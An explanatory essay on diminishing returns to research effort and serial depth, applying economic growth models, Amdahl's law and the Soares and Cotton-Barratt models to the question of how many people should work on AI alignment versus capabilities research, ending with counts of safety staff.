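# Diminishing returns to research effort in AI alignment and capabilities, and what serial progress means for how many people should work on each

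## What returns to research effort are, and why some work cannot be shared out

The returns to research effort in a field are how much more progress the field makes when more effort goes into it. Economists study these returns to explain why incomes grow. In artificial intelligence, they affect how many people should work on capabilities research and how many on alignment research. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Alignment research, the main part of the wider field of AI safety, tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

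Research progress does not rise in proportion to headcount. A thousand people get less done in one year than a hundred do in ten, so hiring alone may not be enough if alignment is on course to come too late. There are three separate reasons for this. The first is duplication, the effort lost when people working at the same time repeat one another's work and spend hours coordinating. The second is rising difficulty. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort than the last. The third is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in a problem that must be done one after another. The term "diminishing returns" often covers all three, which obscures the fact that extra staff and extra years affect them differently.

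### The idea production function

The standard tool is an equation for how fast a field adds to its knowledge. It goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the leading growth models of the early 1990s, a fixed number of researchers kept technology growing at a fixed percentage rate, and a growing number made growth itself speed up without end. Jones argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this, and modified the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same kind of equation to AI research:

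$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta \, R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

A is the field's level of technology, and dA/dt is how much the field adds to it per year. R is the current research effort, measured here as the number of researchers. Delta (δ) is a constant that sets the scale. The argument depends on the two exponents. Lambda (λ), which is between 0 and 1, represents duplication, and beta (β), which is positive, represents rising difficulty.

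If A is fixed, doubling R multiplies yearly progress by 2^λ, which is less than double when λ is below 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δR^λA^(−β), which falls as A rises if R is fixed. Keeping that rate constant therefore requires continual hiring. With a β of 1 and a λ of 0.7, each doubling of A requires about 2.7 times as many staff.

Beta is the net result of two opposing forces, which Jones (2004) describes in *Growth and Ideas*. Past discoveries make present researchers more effective. But a field can also resemble a pond with only a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. When beta is below 1, a larger stock of ideas still lets a researcher produce more new ones per year, though fewer in proportion to the stock. When beta is above 1, the fishing-out effect outweighs the benefit of past discoveries, and a researcher's yearly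 output shrinks as the stock grows. AI research has already made some large gains that can't be repeated. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

Duplication and rising difficulty are hard to tell apart in historical data, because both show up as more researchers and less progress per head. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how research by AI systems would affect the pace of technology, reports that the estimate of beta for the whole economy is 3.1 assuming no duplication (a lambda of 1) and 2.4 assuming a lambda of 0.75. The ratio of lambda to beta is almost the same in both cases (0.32 and 0.31). For some purposes the ratio is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it to ask whether AI systems that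 improve AI software would set off ever faster growth, which in the simplest model happens when the ratio exceeds 1. But choosing between more people and more time requires knowing lambda itself, because lambda determines how much a field loses by hurrying.

### Why lambda is below 1

A chip maker can at least double its output by building a second identical factory, but doubling the inputs to research may not double the discoveries. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea takes nothing away from anyone else's. One chip design can serve ten factories as well as one, but a second copy of the design adds nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of two research teams that do the same work and write the same paper, producing only one discovery between them. Extra researchers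 speed up research only to the extent that people can divide it into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

A toy case shows how quickly overlap builds up. Suppose a field has ten promising directions and each team picks one at random, without knowing the others' choices. Ten teams will cover 6.5 directions on average, and twenty will cover 8.8, so doubling the teams increases coverage by only 35%. Suppose instead that ten teams publish their results after a year, then choose again from the directions that are left. Over the two years they will cover about 9.8 directions, with the same number of team-years as twenty teams working for one year. They cover more because they can see what has already been done, but publishing those results takes time.

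Team members talk to one another, which reduces the overlap but takes time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarizes Brooks's law as saying that the communication burden grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Reading takes time too. In a model from *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), only a researcher already at the frontier can advance it, and each advance leaves everyone else behind until they spend a turn catching up. With N researchers, the frontier moves at a speed of about √(2N/π), which corresponds to a lambda of 0.5. If everyone takes one turn per period, a community of 100 makes about 8 advances and spends the other 92 turns catching up, while a community of 400 makes about 16 advances. The model is harsh because everyone must follow a single frontier, whereas real scientists specialize and ignore most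 of what their colleagues publish. But it shows that lambda can fall well below 1 even when nobody repeats anyone else's work.

Some of what looks like duplication may instead be a fall in average ability as a field grows, because the most able people tend to enter first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this fall accounts for around half of the apparent duplication. The distinction matters for automated researchers (AI systems that do research tasks a skilled person would otherwise do), because the thousandth copy of such a system is as able as the first.

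### What a field loses by hurrying

If lambda is 0.7, for example, doubling the staff multiplies yearly progress by about 1.62 (2 to the power 0.7). Ten times the staff multiplies it by about 5.

Suppose a field has 1,000 person-years to use, where a person-year is one person's work for one year. If 100 people work for ten years, they produce 100^0.7, or about 25 units, each year and 251 units in all. If 1,000 people work for one year, they produce 126 units, about half as much from the same amount of labor. Producing 251 units in that one year would take nearly 2,700 people. So person-years do not convert into calendar time at any fixed rate.

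The same holds for small changes. Suppose the ten-year programme receives another 100 person-years. They add 25 units if the existing hundred people work an eleventh year, but 17 if ten extra people join from the start.

These sums leave out rising difficulty, and it is fair to ask whether it would overturn them. It would not. Tadepalli integrates the equation. For a span of T years the result amounts to

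$$\frac{A(T)^{\beta} - A(0)^{\beta}}{\beta\,\delta} = \int_0^T R(t)^{\lambda}\,dt$$

The integral on the right is the running total of units in the example. That total is the only feature of the schedule that affects the level of technology, so the programme with 251 units ends up ahead whatever beta is. A higher beta only shrinks the lead. With a beta of 2 and a start from almost nothing, twice the units gives 1.4 times the level. A field therefore faces the same difficulty at a given level of technology however quickly it gets there, whereas the loss from duplication grows with speed.

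### Steps that have to wait

The equation does not include serial depth. The classic argument about it comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) was responding to people who expected great advances from linking many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions executed in production went on managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Data management alone would therefore limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors handled the rest.

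Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of the work is parallelizable, meaning that workers can divide it among themselves and do it at the same time, then n workers finish 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast as one. If p is 95%, the speedup cannot exceed 20 times, however many workers there are.

For example, a research problem might take one person 20 years, of which 5 are strictly sequential because each result is the starting point for the next. If the other 15 years of work divide perfectly, n people need 5 + 15/n years. Three people need 10 years and fifteen need 6, but no number of people can finish in under 5. If all fifteen stay on the payroll throughout, the problem takes 90 person-years instead of 20, because fourteen of them have nothing to do on it during the sequential part.

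The power law, R to the power lambda, has no way to express such a minimum. Here is the same 20-year problem under both assumptions:

| People | Years needed if 5 of the 20 are sequential | Years needed under a power law with lambda 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.16 |

The columns nearly agree for two people, but for a thousand the power law gives a solution time of about two months. A lower lambda would only make the time fall more slowly. It would still approach zero, because any positive power of R grows without limit. In the sequential case, the effective lambda falls as staff grows. In this example it is 0.75 for one person, 0.23 for ten and 0.03 for a hundred. An accurate measurement of returns taken while the field was small would therefore give a very bad forecast for a much larger field.

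Trammell objects to the standard models on these grounds. He imagines a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because someone has to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research has similar chains of steps. A training run consists partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only something like faster chips will shorten each experiment. Serial depth can change. In the factory, an accurate simulator would let the engineers run tests in parallel that they now have to run in turn, though somebody would have to build the simulator first.

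Another footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits the point to Trammell, shows how much the choice of curve matters. If researchers take the easily divided tasks first, progress might rise with the logarithm of effort instead of with a power of it. Suppose both curves have the same present-day lambda of 0.75, research effort is multiplied by ten million, and rising difficulty is ignored. Progress then becomes about 178,000 times as fast under the power law but only 13 times as fast under the logarithm, although the logarithm has no ceiling either.

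There is evidence that Amdahl's reasoning applies to teams doing cognitive work as well as to processors, at least when the workers are AI agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) varied how far subtasks depended on one another and then added agents. Amdahl's law bounded the gains. Tasks with mixed dependencies gained less from extra agents, and highly serial tasks gained practically nothing. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, evaluated 180 configurations of agents and found that coordination greatly improved performance on parallelizable tasks but reduced it on sequential ones. The first study fixed the dependencies beforehand, whereas a research field usually learns what its next step is by finishing the present one, so nobody can work out a figure like the "5 of 20 years" from a plan.

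Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size. Gustafson's law, a well-known reply that *The Novelty Bottleneck* sets beside Amdahl's, starts from the fact that people with more processors usually tackle bigger problems rather than just finishing the old ones sooner. Scientific fields do the same. In six years, fifteen people can complete the sequential core and the 15 years of divisible work in the example, while thirty people can complete the same core and 30 years' worth of divisible work. The extra staff let the field learn more in the same time. The serial limit binds when a field needs one particular result by a particular date. People disagree about whether alignment is like that, with some long chain of insights that has to be complete before very capable AI systems arrive.

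Given these limits, anyone who wants safety research to be further along by that date can add people to it, take people away from capabilities research, or gain time by some other means. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares similar rules for an AI laboratory's computing power. One rule moves computing power from customers to safety and leaves capabilities research alone. Another halts capabilities research for a set number of months and gives its share to safety. Applied to people instead of computing power, the first rule would raise R in the safety field but would not speed up a chain of steps that must happen in order. The second would raise R during the halt and also delay capabilities progress by the length of the halt. Taking away only some of the capabilities researchers gains less time, and how much less depends on the lambda of their field. A field with heavy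 duplication can lose a good part of its staff and slow down only a little.

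## The view that alignment research is short of calendar time

Some researchers think alignment depends on a long chain of insights, so it needs more years far more than it needs more people. The argument began when Yudkowsky (2013) asked, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, whether a world whose economy grows by 1% a year would handle AI better than one whose economy grows by 4%.

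### Growth and the race to build AI

Friendly AI (FAI) is an older name for powerful AI with goals that are good for humanity, and unfriendly AI is powerful AI without such goals. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had grown up believing that economic growth was one of the best things there is. But he expected the long-run future to depend on which kind of AI came first, and he thought that if unfriendly AI came first, the most likely reason would be the serial depth of Friendly AI research. Researchers would have to work out how an AI can keep rewriting itself without its goals drifting, and perhaps also how to give it the right goals to begin with. He expected this work to be mathematical and to depend on insight. He thought the builders of an unfriendly AI could cobble together many separate pieces until something worked, and would also benefit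 more from raw computing power.

If that is right, economic growth favors unfriendly AI over Friendly AI. A richer world has more people working on AI at once and reaches any given level of technology sooner, so less of its research happens in sequence. This does little harm to work on unfriendly AI, but it takes away years that Friendly AI research can't make up by adding people. Yudkowsky said he would rather have unfriendly AI due in 2055 than in 2035.

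He granted that growth also pays for safety research, but it pays for the rest of AI research too, which was much larger and which he thought made better use of simultaneous workers. To separate the effect of time from the effect of wealth, he suggested imagining that the world had reached its 2013 level of development ten years early, in 2003. Everyone would be just as rich, but the people working on Friendly AI would have had ten years less to think. He wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should take or avoid chances to speed up the economy, and was not proposing that anyone try to slow it.

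A reader of the paper *Existential risk and economic growth* asked its author about a similar argument from Wei Dai, who had also taken part in the 2013 discussion. Dai's argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Dai argues that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and currently gets less effort, so slower growth gives people more time to address this. This version leaves out serial depth, which I think weakens it.

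If a slower economy slowed safety and capabilities work in equal proportion, the two would finish in the same order, only later. Slower growth changes the order only if some part of safety work moves at a pace that doesn't depend on the economy. This could be true of hard ideas that have to be worked out one after another, or of the gradual spread of concern about AI.

### Christiano's objection

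Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the argument needs five claims to hold at once:

1. The welfare of the future depends mostly on whether Friendly or unfriendly AI arrives.
2. One of them will arrive quite soon, and the relevant research is already under way.
3. Which one arrives depends mainly on whether a theory of stable goals is ready.
4. What makes that theory harder than building unfriendly AI is mainly its serial depth.
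5. An extra 1% of economic activity this year noticeably changes how much AI research happens in parallel.

Christiano gave none of these five claims more than a 50% chance of being true, and he put the chance that all five are true below 1%. Five independent claims at exactly 50% would give about 3%, so he must have thought some of them less likely than 50%. Even if the whole story were true, he guessed that a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected loss of 0.00002%. He expected other effects of growth, such as a lower cumulative risk of war, to be several orders of magnitude larger.

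Yudkowsky answered with his own odds. He gave 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 that the future depends on which kind of AI arrives. He merged the claims about theory and serial depth into the single claim that Friendly AI contains insight-heavy problems, which are harder to divide among people than the work of cobbling together an unfriendly AI. He gave this claim odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. He gave 10 to 1 or better that growth affects AI research, and dismissed the claim about timing because even 80 years would not have reassured him. Converting these odds to probabilities and multiplying them gives the argument a probability of between a half and three quarters.

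He also complained that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. A long enough list of requirements would have made the moon landing look impossible. Christiano replied that this described his opponent's argument accurately, since it relied on one particular route, whereas growth could turn out harmless or helpful in many ways.

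The two men were partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether growth raises or lowers the odds, while Christiano cared about how large that effect is compared with growth's other effects. Christiano has the better case on growth itself. Growth speeds up what people are trying to do, but it doesn't speed up wars and accidents to the same extent, so a faster-growing world should have had fewer of them by the time it reaches any given technology. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it.

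This objection is much weaker when the choice is between careers in alignment and capabilities research, because someone who joins a capabilities team directly affects when AI arrives, rather than acting through a small change in the world economy. The claims about theory and serial depth still matter, but Christiano had a separate doubt about those. Suppose the safety of a dam depends on understanding it before building it. Hiring more people to work on the dam would not normally make them less likely to understand it in time, unless the extra people sped up the building more than the understanding.

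### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, accepted all the other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect on serial work, more like slowing time down than speeding it up. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, without having to hand the work over to a newcomer halfway through. For example, robotic cars and better coffee lids give researchers more time to think.

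Suppose that Friendly AI needs 25 years of sequential work and that unfriendly AI is 26 years away. If better tools let everyone do 10% more research per year, the sequential work takes 22.7 years and unfriendly AI arrives in 23.6, so Friendly AI still comes first. Unfriendly AI would come first only if growth sped it up more, for instance through cheaper computing power, or if some of the 25 years consisted of waiting that no tool can shorten. Grace agreed that growth might speed up other things without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, but she did not find this obvious.

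Her objection works against the argument about growth in general. It is a much weaker defense of a capabilities researcher who brings AGI forward by two years, because alignment researchers get no extra hours to make up for the lost time unless the new AI systems help them.

### Why a good ratio may not be enough

Many people judge such trades by the principle of differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. A 2019 version put more weight on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. Applied to AI research, the principle suggests comparing how far a project advances alignment with how far it advances capabilities.

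Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that it is often hard to say which technologies belong on which side. A missile shield protects the country that owns it, but could also make that country more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could shorten the dangerous period between the invention of destructive nanotechnology and the deployment of defenses. Nielsen suspects that few people today would agree, and wonders whether people's classifications follow whatever risk is in the news. He recommends that people with different views assess each line of work independently and repeatedly.

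Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, raised a different problem in 2022. He kept meeting researchers who said their work was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than it advanced capabilities. He thought most such work did more harm than good, even if the researchers had measured both effects correctly. The comparison leaves out which part of alignment the work advances.

His toy model supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of those come in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (More realistically, he said, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The remaining 100 person-years form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. People can work on all four at once, so the whole problem takes at least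 25 years.

Forty fully effective people could meet that minimum. Four would take one long piece each, and the other 36 would each do five of the short ones. At the more realistic rate, where one person-year in twenty counts, the short pieces would need 720 people instead of 36. Adding more people beyond that would not finish the work sooner.

Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, which leaves a year to spare. A new line of research completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work, nine tenths of the total labor of alignment, but its side effect on capabilities (its capability externality) brings AGI forward by two years. The field now has 24 years for work that takes 25. Soares calls this trade a death sentence. The field had time to do the divisible work anyway, so finishing it early does not make up for the lost years.

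### Which work Soares considers serial

For Soares, the clearest example of serial work is theoretical research into what minds and optimization are and which concepts are right for thinking about them. He compares this to Einstein's general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he doubts anyone could have done without withdrawing for several years to rethink the subject. He also thinks that technical fields often form around slightly wrong concepts. The people who built the field are too used to those concepts to replace them, so the field has to wait for a new generation that knows the technical material and is young enough to see it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, 25 years is an optimistic estimate of how long they will take.

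He puts the study of a finished artificial mind at the other extreme. With good enough tools for looking inside it, a large number of researchers could divide up the work of finding out what it thinks and how. Most current alignment research falls in between. His rule of thumb is that work is easier to divide when it is close to observing how present systems behave, and harder when it depends on a good theoretical framework.

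This is why Soares rejects a common defense of capabilities research, that it brings forward the day when alignment researchers have a real artificial mind to study. According to this defense, the best scientists will by then want to work on alignment, money will be plentiful, and a few calendar years will contain many researcher-years. Soares doubts there will be even a few years, because several groups would probably make the key discoveries at about the same time, laboratories publish too much and guard their secrets badly, and excited people would talk themselves into going ahead. Even if the researcher-years did arrive, they would be years of parallel rather than serial work.

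He is more supportive of agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, although it too might advance capabilities. He believes that its progress is much more serial than in most alignment work, and that its researchers are more likely to keep a dangerous result to themselves. He would therefore accept some risk of losing time in exchange for progress on the work that takes longest. But he was too pessimistic about agent foundations to want everyone working on it.

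*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* accepts his diagnosis and asks for techniques that would let theorists divide up the work. In his model, a technique that cut the long pieces from 25 years to 23 would be worth the same as a two-year delay to AGI, without the difficulty of persuading anyone to slow down.

### If nobody knows how long the serial part is

The result in the toy model depends heavily on the exact figure of 25 years. Soares offers that figure as an illustration, based on his reading of the history of science, and his real view is more complicated. Other estimates are no more certain. A later paper, *How hard a problem is alignment*, suggests that the field might be 10% done, mostly because of progress in the previous five years or so. At a constant pace the rest would take about 45 years, but this estimate doesn't separate sequential work from work that could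 be done in parallel.

Suppose instead that the serial part could take anywhere from 5 to 45 years, with every length equally likely. The average is still 25. With 26 years until AGI, the chance of finishing the serial part in time is (26 − 5)/40, or 52.5%. With 24 years, it is 47.5%. Losing those two years lowers the chance by five percentage points, which is serious but far from fatal.

Success requires the parallel work as well. If the two parts are independent, the chance of success is the product of their separate chances, and the trade pays when it raises the chance of finishing the parallel work by more than 52.5/47.5 − 1, or about 10.5% in relative terms. Going from 50% to 56% would be enough. The result changes as the spread narrows around 25:

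| Possible length of the serial part | Chance of finishing in 26 years | Chance of finishing in 24 years | Relative gain in parallel work needed to justify the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 25 years | 100% | 0% | No gain is enough |
| 23 to 27 years | 75% | 25% | 200% |
| 20 to 30 years | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 15 to 35 years | 55% | 45% | 22% |
| 5 to 45 years | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.5% |

So whether to accept the trade depends on how certain someone is about the number of sequential years alignment needs. Someone confident that it needs about 25 should refuse almost any such trade, while someone who has little idea should accept a fair number of them.

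Soares has a good reply even in the bottom row. If the field already has more than about a 90% chance of finishing the parallel work, raising that chance to certainty would not make up for the lost two years. He does think that parallel labor is not the bottleneck. The independence assumption may also make the trade look better than it is. If alignment turns out to be easy, the serial and parallel parts may both be short, and then extra parallel work comes mostly in cases where the field would have managed without it.

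The time remaining matters too. For a spread that starts at *a* years, a deadline of *T* years that falls within the spread, and a loss of *d* years, the relative gain needed is

$$\frac{d}{T-d-a}$$

With *a* = 5 and *d* = 2, it is 10.5% when AGI is 26 years away but 67% when AGI is 10 years away. In the 10-year case, the serial part starts with only a 12.5% chance of finishing, and the trade reduces that to 7.5%. A person can therefore be very unsure about serial depth and still agree with Soares, provided they expect AGI soon.

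The spread is also a better guide than the fixed figure for a single project, which is unlikely to lose the field two years. Uncertainty makes large losses of time less catastrophic, but it also means that every small loss does some harm. If the field needed exactly 25 years of serial work and had exactly 26, a project that lost it a week would do no harm, because there would be a year to spare. With the 5-to-45-year spread, losing a week lowers the chance of finishing by about 0.05 percentage points. To make up for that, the project has to raise the chance of finishing the parallel work by about 0.09% in relative terms.

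### What the toy model leaves out

The range of 5 to 45 years could describe one chain of unknown length that everyone has to complete, or several independent approaches, some quicker than others, any one of which would be enough. In the second case extra people help a great deal, because they can start more approaches. If three approaches each take 5 to 45 years, the chance that at least one finishes within 26 years is 1 − 0.475³, or 89%, compared with 52.5% for one approach. Losing two years lowers the chance for three approaches to 86%. Soares has considered a version in which every researcher's own approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, so adding researchers doesn't bring the solution any sooner. He called the model crude, and its conclusion depends on all the approaches taking equally long.

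The model also assumes that all the serial work can start now. One commenter pointed out that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, may have serial steps that require more advanced systems to study. Researchers can make little sense of the features that small image-recognition networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those in larger networks trained on photographs. If the last ten years of serial work cannot begin until some more advanced system exists, the time available for that work is the interval between that system and AGI. Building that system sooner would help if AGI's arrival date stayed the same. Another commenter questioned whether it would, since the same research might bring both forward equally.

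Another reason for doubt is that nobody has a list of the serial steps, and parallel research may be how people learn which long projects are worth starting. A field that neglected parallel research to save time could spend 25 years on the wrong theory.

Several of these difficulties come from modeling the serial work in alignment but not in capabilities. A commenter asked Soares for a similar model of building AGI without aligning it. Suppose that AGI also needs some work that must be done in sequence over 26 years, along with a lot of divisible work that will be finished well before then. A project that speeds up only the divisible work would then not make AGI arrive any sooner, so it could contribute to alignment without reducing the time available. The serial steps in AI training that Trammell describes give some reason to expect such limits on capabilities research. The commenter guessed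 that Soares would say AGI needs few further serial steps, if any, because developers may get there by extending current methods. Soares's argument depends on something close to that, because it works only if adding people speeds up capabilities research but not the decisive part of alignment research.

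## The view that the smaller field gains most from another researcher

One argument for adding the next researcher to safety rather than capabilities is that safety is a much smaller field. One more researcher adds 0.1% to the staff of a field of 1,000, but only 0.01% to a field of 10,000. If a 1% rise in effort brings the same amount of progress in either field, that person adds ten times as much progress in the smaller one.

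The argument assumes that progress rises with the logarithm of effort:

$$P = k \ln N + c, \qquad \frac{dP}{dN} = \frac{k}{N}$$

In a logarithmic model, progress is P = c + k ln N, where N is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and k is how much the field gains from a given percentage rise in effort. Each doubling of N adds about 0.69k, whether the field goes from 10 people to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. One additional researcher adds about k/N, so when two fields have the same k, the smaller field gains more from another researcher.

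People who compare social problems call this factor neglectedness and consider it alongside a problem's importance and its tractability, which corresponds to k. Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived a similar three-part formula in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, starting from the assumption that we don't know how hard a problem is.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

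Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or to write down a concrete description of human values. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, also by Owen Cotton-Barratt, models such a problem as completely unsolved until people have put in D units of effort, and completely solved after that. His rough test for deep ignorance is that no tenfold range of D should get more than 30% of the probability.

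The simplest way to represent this is to treat every doubling of D as equally likely between x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most. The chance of success by the time the field has spent z is then

$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

and one more unit of effort raises it by 1/(z ln(y/x)). Suppose x is 100 person-years and y is a million. Each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra person-year adds about 1 chance in 9,200 when the field has already spent 1,000, and 1 in 92,000 when it has spent 10,000.

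Those are the odds before anyone starts. After z units of effort without success, we know that D is greater than z, which raises the chance that the next unit succeeds to 1/(z ln(y/z)). In the example, the odds become 1 in 6,900 after 1,000 person-years and 1 in 46,000 after 10,000, so success is 6.7 times as likely on the less-studied problem, instead of ten times. With a Pareto distribution, which puts no upper limit on difficulty, the chance is α/z, where α describes how quickly very high difficulties become unlikely. If α is the same for both problems, the factor is ten again.

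The logarithm here describes what someone who knows very little should expect before the work begins. The work itself will feel different, because it produces no result until it reaches the threshold, when the whole result arrives at once.

### Fields with many problems

Most fields contain many problems, and their actual progress can follow a logarithm too. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) made this claim about fields whose problems are varied and need solving only once. Suppose a field has 30 equally valuable problems, of which ten take about one person-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten take 10 person-years, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each group brings the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times the effort.

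The order in which researchers take up problems matters less than one might think. Cotton-Barratt also tried the case where researchers know nothing and work on every problem at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the return on an extra unit of effort fell to about a quarter of its value between 200 and 1,000 units, where a logarithmic curve would give a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2, because effort was concentrating on the few problems left. He suspects that this slower fall is mostly an artifact, since real fields tend to find new questions.

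Historical evidence suggests that returns to research may be logarithmic. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources, though he grants that this may not be entirely because easy discoveries are running out. A steady flow of discoveries also fits the standard equation for idea production, if progress means percentage growth in technology. In that equation, k depends partly on beta, which measures how fast problems get harder, so a field whose problems get harder faster gains less from each additional 1% of effort.

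So two fields need not have the same k, and measuring k requires an agreed unit of progress. Cotton-Barratt gives a made-up example in which spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase in spending then adds 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy. Alignment has no comparable accepted measure of progress.

### When only the best attempt counts

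A logarithm can also arise when a field keeps only its best result. Suppose *n* teams each propose a method for training safe AI systems, the quality of each proposal is an independent random draw, and developers adopt the best one.

If the quality of proposals follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has a thin tail, the expected quality of the best of *n* teams' proposals is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, or close to ln *n* + 0.58. This is 2.9 for ten teams, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand. The last team adds exactly 1/*n*, as in the 1/N rule, because its proposal has a 1-in-*n* chance of being the best and, if it is, beats the runner-up by 1 on average.

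A Pareto tail is much heavier. The chance that a proposal's quality exceeds *q* falls as *q* to the power −*a*, and for any *a* above 1 the expected best quality grows roughly as *n* to the power 1/*a*. (If *a* is 1 or below, the average is infinite.) With an *a* of 2, doubling the number of teams multiplies the expected best by 1.41, so it is 5.7 with ten teams, 17.7 with a hundred and 56 with a thousand. Extra teams remain worth having in a larger field because they can still find proposals far better than the others.

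Cotton-Barratt excludes such cases from his law by assuming that no discovery is far larger than the next. Alignment may not meet this condition. If one insight would solve most of the problem, the average benefit of an extra attempt falls more slowly than 1/N.

Other evidence also points to slower declines. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whose work Cotton-Barratt reports, found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Alignment is a new field, so the square-root pattern may apply to it, though the number of contributors is a poor measure of progress. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that the funder Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modeled the charity evaluator GiveWell's returns with an exponent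 of 0.375, which makes the value of an extra dollar fall much more slowly.

The choice of curve has a large effect on how much better off the smaller field is:

| How progress grows with the number of researchers | Where the curve comes from | Progress from one more person in a field of 1,000, compared with one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln N | Logarithmic returns, or best of *n* with an exponential tail | 10 times |
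| N^0.5 | Wagner-Döbler's new fields, or best of *n* with a Pareto tail at *a* = 2 | 3.2 times |
| N^0.625 | Open Philanthropy's exponent for GiveWell | 2.4 times |
| N^0.7 | Duplication with a lambda of 0.7 | 2.0 times |
| N | No diminishing returns | 1 time |

The smaller field gains more from another researcher on every curve except the last, but often only two or three times as much, and a modest difference in k could cancel that advantage.

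### How many people work in each field

The most detailed count of safety researchers is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). It lists 68 active organizations that do technical safety research, with the equivalent of 620 full-time staff, and another 45 that work on policy, governance and advocacy, with the equivalent of 489. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 and 100 staff, respectively. The technical figure is more relevant here, though it also includes work outside alignment, such as AI security and testing models for dangerous abilities. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, and Anthropic, with 40.

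McAleese used an AI research tool to find organizations and then estimated their staff from their websites. Some errors make the total too high. For example, Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. But an academic who works on technical safety objected that the list counts only people employed at AI safety organizations and misses those who do the same work elsewhere without calling it AI safety. He expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

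Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported a much higher count in March 2026. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had asked the firm to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles after the companies declined to give her staffing figures. Glass.ai defined safety broadly, covering security and the effects of chatbots on users' mental health, and it included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for rewards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the figures too low. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure. Replacing McAleese's 85 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Glass.ai's 373 raises his total to about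 900.

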